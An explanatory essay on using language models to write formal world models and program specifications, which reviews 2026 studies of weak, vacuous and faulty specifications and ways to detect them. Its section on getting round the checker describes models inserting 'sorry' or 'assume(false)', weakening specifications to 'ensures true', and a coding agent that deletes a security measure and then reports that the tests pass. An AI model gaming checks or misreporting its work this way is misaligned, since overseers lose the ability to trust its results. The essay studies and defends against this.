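The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects to revisit several questions before then. One is how quickly verification can spread from cybersecurity to engineering and other decisions, and whether this will justify another call for applications in 2027. Another is who will maintain the open-source tools after the programme ends.

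It is unclear how far the programme depends on AI systems that are already well behaved. Ammann assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without being trusted blindly, but writes that the size of the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She isn't sure whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". A deceptive agent could do more damage by helping to write the specification than by writing a bad proof.

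## World models and specifications written by language models

Cyc's staff spent about 2,000 person-years writing down common knowledge by hand. A language model can now turn a paragraph of English into a formal model of a situation, or into a specification for a program, in a single request. If people could rely on these drafts, the work that overwhelmed Cyc would take far less labor. In 2026, several research groups tested how good the drafts are.

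### Five language models and 44 situations

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 short scenarios. Ten were toy examples for testing their scoring method. The others were nine games with known rules, eleven situations involving, for example, scarce resources or limits on authority, and fourteen that depend on local customs. Five language models had to describe these in a standard form, as games with chance and hidden information. Such a description lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of each result, and what each player observes. A planning program can then use it to work out, for example, whether a player can undo an action.

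The researchers checked 410 of these world models at three levels:

- The mechanical check shows whether a world model runs and is consistent, for instance whether the probabilities of an action's results add up to 1.
- The structural check compares its states, actions and results with those of a reference.
- The semantic check looks for elements that the scenario requires and for assumptions that it doesn't support.

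On the nine games, 134 of 135 world models passed the mechanical check, but only 28 matched the researchers' reference. Each world model also received a structural score, which is lower if it leaves out parts of the reference or adds parts that aren't in it. The average score was 0.37 out of 1, and half of the world models scored below 0.18.

In the games, the main error was adding things the game didn't have. One game has only two bid levels, and its instructions rule out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four levels and 101 states. All 27 of its game models passed the mechanical check, yet it had the lowest average structural score of the five language models, 0.17. The semantic check detected none of these errors and passed all 135 game models.

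In the open-ended situations, most of the language models made the opposite error. Four of the five reproduced only 21 to 38% of the reference's content, although the reference supported most of what they wrote. The models also disagreed about basic matters, such as whether chance played a part. Claude Opus 5 included chance in its descriptions of ten of the eleven situations, while GPT-5.6 Sol included it in only one.

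Omissions are usually worse than additions for a safety proof, because they can make the model unsound. Additions may or may not matter. Suppose a language model had written the world model for the tank with the forgotten valve. Inventing a second leaking valve could only have made the verifier reject more controllers, but inventing an overflow pipe could have made it approve a controller that floods the room.

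These figures don't mean that four out of five world models were wrong, because the structural check marks down a more detailed description of the same game even if it leaves nothing out. It did this to three of the ten handwritten toy examples. Scores also varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some games allow several reasonable descriptions. The check covered only the first three steps of each game, so it may have missed later differences. The researchers had also switched off reasoning for the games, so the language models had to answer without working through the problem first.

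Djaffal and colleagues planned to have people judge which differences were real errors, but had not yet done so. They also didn't test whether a planner would choose worse actions with the generated models. Their results are good evidence that a world model can run perfectly and still describe a different problem from the one its readers have in mind, but they don't show how often such a model would lead to a bad decision.

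In one of the scenarios about local customs, an office robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. The researchers changed only the location. For India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world in which the robot could get from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. For a Native American setting in the United States, the same complaint led through a chain of 16 states. A proof that the robot never acts before a proper inquiry might therefore succeed in one country and fail in the other. But the change of country may have had little to do with the difference, because there was only one world model for each combination and even identical requests gave varying results. In the games, only 4 of 45 pairs of a language model and a game matched the reference in all three attempts.

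### A model of people

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a guardrail for AI can't avoid cases like the complaint. His guardrail is a program that can veto whatever a neural network proposes. Much of the harm AI might do depends on how people think and behave, so a guardrail that models only physics would miss it. He concludes that the world model must cover the social and mental worlds too. He also holds that it must be symbolic, meaning ordinary software made of explicit facts and rules.

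Worden's argument for symbols starts from a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we learn that 120 entries are right and almost nothing about the others, because there is no general rule to test. We trust a pocket calculator because engineers have a short theory of how it works, which they can use to prove that it multiplies any two numbers correctly. He thinks a neural network is like the table, since the only full theory of it is a list of billions of weights.

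This claim is too general. Researchers have used only such a list to prove that the ACAS Xu networks behave as required over whole regions of inputs. The claim holds in practice for large language models, because no verifier can handle them yet.

Making the world model symbolic solves only part of the problem. Every world model in Djaffal and colleagues' study was symbolic, with named states and explicit probabilities, yet many differed widely. An engineer can find mistakes in such a model by reading it, which she can't do with a network's weights, but she has to know enough about the situation to recognise them.

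This is much harder for the social world. Worden concedes that theories of society lack the clear limits of theories in physics and predict far less. He would have the guardrail treat many outcomes as possible and follow the principle "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen". A guardrail that followed this principle strictly might refuse most ordinary conversations. It would also need a record of what the user and the AI both take for granted in a conversation, such as who "he" is in "he will come". Worden has built a small working model of this in ordinary software, but calls the full task a challenging research problem.

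### A sorting function that loses the list

A specification for a small program is a far easier thing to write than a model of society. The task is to turn what someone wants, expressed in ordinary language, into a formula that is true of the acceptable results and no others. Researchers call this intent formalisation. Here is a well-known way to get it wrong:

    Specification:  the result of sort(list) is in increasing order
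    Program:        sort(list):
                        return the empty list
    Verifier:       proved

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the result be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. The proof that the program meets the specification is valid, but the program throws away the user's data. The specification also needs to require that the result contain the same items as the original list, each the same number of times.

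A specification like this is too weak, though people often call it vacuous. Strictly, a specification is vacuous if it rules nothing out, either because its precondition (which describes the allowed inputs) is never true or because its postcondition (which describes the allowed results) is always true. The sorting specification isn't vacuous in this sense, because it rejects the result 2, 1. A verifier can often detect strict vacuity without knowing what the author wanted, but recognizing that the sorting specification is too weak requires knowing what sorting is meant to do.

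In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that weak specifications are much more common than vacuous ones. They had language models write a specification and a proof for each of 762 programs, using several methods, which produced 13,716 files. The verifier accepted about half. The researchers then checked the specifications in 7,081 accepted files for vacuity, ran them against test cases, and compared them with a reference. The specification was vacuous in 104 files and failed on test cases in 1,672. Only 42% of the files passed all three checks.

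In one task, the program had to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the specification would have allowed [9].

The 42% figure is probably too pessimistic. More than half of the failures occurred only because the verifier couldn't prove that the specification matched the reference, which may have been due to the verifier's limitations. The study also used older language models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4. Still, the study gives a good reason not to judge a system by how often its proofs succeed. One DeepSeek model's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4's, but its specifications were not clearly closer to the references.

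### Errors in the reference answers

People make these mistakes too. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems for testing AI. For each one, an AI system has to write a formal specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a human-written one, and then write a program and prove it correct. In the original 2025 tests, no system completed every step for more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the tests with three newer AI agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and the best of them completed 59.

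They then had the agents explain the failures. In 80 of the 161 problems, the agents found a fault in the human-written reference. CLEVER's developers reviewed these findings and accepted every one. In another 13, the English description had more than one defensible reading, and the agents had chosen a different one from the reference.

Most of the faulty references contained slips in Lean and not misunderstandings of the problem. The commonest was to write "and" in place of "if ... then", as in this invented example:

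    Meant:    for every n,  if n > 0 then f(n) divides n
    Written:  for every n,  n > 0 and f(n) divides n

The written version is false when n is 0, whatever f returns, so no program can satisfy it. An engineer would discover this kind of mistake when she tried to prove her program correct, but she wouldn't discover a specification that was too weak, because the proof would succeed. Proof attempts exposed only about half of the faulty references, and the agent that used Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the others.

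Proving two specifications equivalent isn't a reliable test either. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. Two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore count as equivalent, even if one is about sorting and the other about prime numbers. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each specification on particular inputs and outputs instead of using equivalence proofs. The problems came from the same collection as CLEVER's. A language model had to prove that the specification accepts every correct output, and it also looked for incorrect outputs that the specification accepts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best of the six models, but only 28% of its specifications passed every stage.

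The low score reflects a weak prover at least as much as bad specifications, so it isn't an error rate. About a fifth of that model's specifications failed at the start because they weren't valid code. And when the researchers put their own carefully reviewed specifications through the part of the test with correct outputs, only 30% passed, because the language model couldn't find the proofs. As Yang and colleagues point out, a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one leaves it unclear whether the specification or the prover caused the failure.

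### Ways round the checker

An AI system can also get a proof accepted without doing what people wanted. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested how well language models could write programs and proofs to satisfy them. The paper calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever code comes back. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny.

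The simplest way to get past a proof checker is to leave out part of the proof. In Lean, a programmer can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and the file will still compile, with a warning. In Verus, a programmer can write "assume(false)", and the verifier will accept whatever follows. Bursuc and colleagues used software to search every answer for such tricks, including some they discovered only when language models used them in the experiments.

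Another way is to weaken the specification. The researchers used language models to translate specifications from one formal language to another. A translation could replace a complicated postcondition with "ensures true", which every program satisfies, or replace the body of a definition with a default value. They therefore had a language model compare each translation with the original. When they inspected a random sample themselves, they still found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others had been incomplete when people first wrote them.

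A search for forbidden words can catch "sorry", but there is no list of all the ways a specification can be too weak. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 630 C programs. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% when the paper stopped counting answers that deceived the prover or ignored constraints in the surrounding code.

The risk is greatest when one AI system writes both the specification and the program. If its training rewards accepted proofs, a weak specification earns the same reward as a good one and takes less work. A sensible precaution is to finalize the specification before work on the program starts, and to let only the specification's owner change it.

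### Finding out what a specification allows

The easiest protection is a vacuity check. The verifier tries to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition is always true, and if either proof succeeds, the specification needs rewriting. Sosso and colleagues also suggest asking for at least one program that provably satisfies the specification, which would expose the mistake with "and". The specification that lets a sorting function return an empty list would pass both checks.

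Mutation tests can catch a specification that accepts incorrect programs. An engineer takes a correct program, makes small changes that break it, and checks whether the specification rejects the results. Suppose she changes a sorting program so that it drops the last item of its output. The input 3, 1, 2 then gives 1, 2. A specification that requires only that the numbers be in order accepts this, and she can see at once that it should also have required all three.

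This works only if the tests include the right cases. To measure how well tests detect errors, Wang and colleagues made 943 slightly altered versions of correct specifications. Their tests caught 82% of the changes. One change they missed deleted the condition that a number N must be greater than zero. Every invalid input in the tests also broke another rule, that N must equal the length of a list, so the altered specification still rejected them all. The tests also missed all 72 changes that made a specification require more of the result, because the programs already met the stronger requirements.

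Another approach is to show people what a specification would allow. Many people who can't read a page of logic can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose someone wants a program that finds the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, but the specification only requires it to find a 20. She may not notice the omission in a formula, but she will if a tool shows her that the third 20 would also count as correct. ARIA's plan for tools that show people unusual cases relies on people recognising errors this way.

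*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) turned specifications into programs that can run on test cases. It used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website where contestants write inputs to expose mistakes in one another's programs. These inputs made good tests because they were aimed at programs that had already passed the official tests. The best language model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 78% of the problems.

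GPT-5.3 Codex scored 58%. The researchers examined 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification and each input had just one right answer. It could write a correct Python program for 153 of them, so it was evidently better at solving a problem than at stating what counts as a solution. It was also unreliable at reviewing specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones it had written itself.

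People can also have two authors formalise the same thing separately, then use a prover to look for contradictions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) does this for programming tasks in which the description and the tests might conflict. One AI agent translates the description into Lean without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests. Lean then checks whether a program that follows the description must fail a test. In one example of the damage such conflicts can do, a coding agent given a deliberately corrupted test deleted a security measure that the description had asked it to keep, then reported that all the tests had passed.

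The method detected up to 73% of the conflicts that the researchers had planted and proved up to 51%. They checked 60 of the proofs by hand and found that 52 rested on faithful translations. The other eight were valid proofs about something other than the actual task. Agreement between the two translations is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the same language model wrote both in each run and could have misread an ambiguous word the same way twice.

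Comparing specifications works better when their authors really differ, and it can correct people's mistakes as well as machines'. Wang and colleagues' reference specification for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array. Five language models had produced 11 accepted files for this task, and all 11 included that requirement. When the researchers added it to the reference, the verifier could prove that 10 of the 11 files matched the reference.

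### From the description to the world

These results show that some of the judging of specifications, like the writing, is starting to take less human work. In the CLEVER audit, AI agents compared formulas with English descriptions and found 80 errors that the benchmark's makers had missed. Agents that can do this for sorting and prime numbers may soon be able to do it for the rules of a power grid.

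But the agents were comparing one text with another. A world model has to agree with the world, and the description it comes from may already leave out something important. A proof checker can't catch this, because it takes the world model as given. Writing a world model has become easier, but checking that it is true still takes a measurement or someone who knows the place it describes.

The tank shows how little the other checks would help. Suppose two language models receive the same drawings, which omit the old cleaning valve. Both write that filling adds 10 litres a minute, so comparing their answers reveals no disagreement. The specification that the level must stay at or below 100 litres passes a vacuity check. When a mutation test raises the controller's threshold from 90 litres to 95, the verifier rejects the altered controller, as it should. An engineer who looks at sample predictions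 sees the level rise from 60 litres to 70 in a minute and finds nothing odd.

If the valve is open that day and she fills the real tank for a minute, she will read 73 litres on the gauge.
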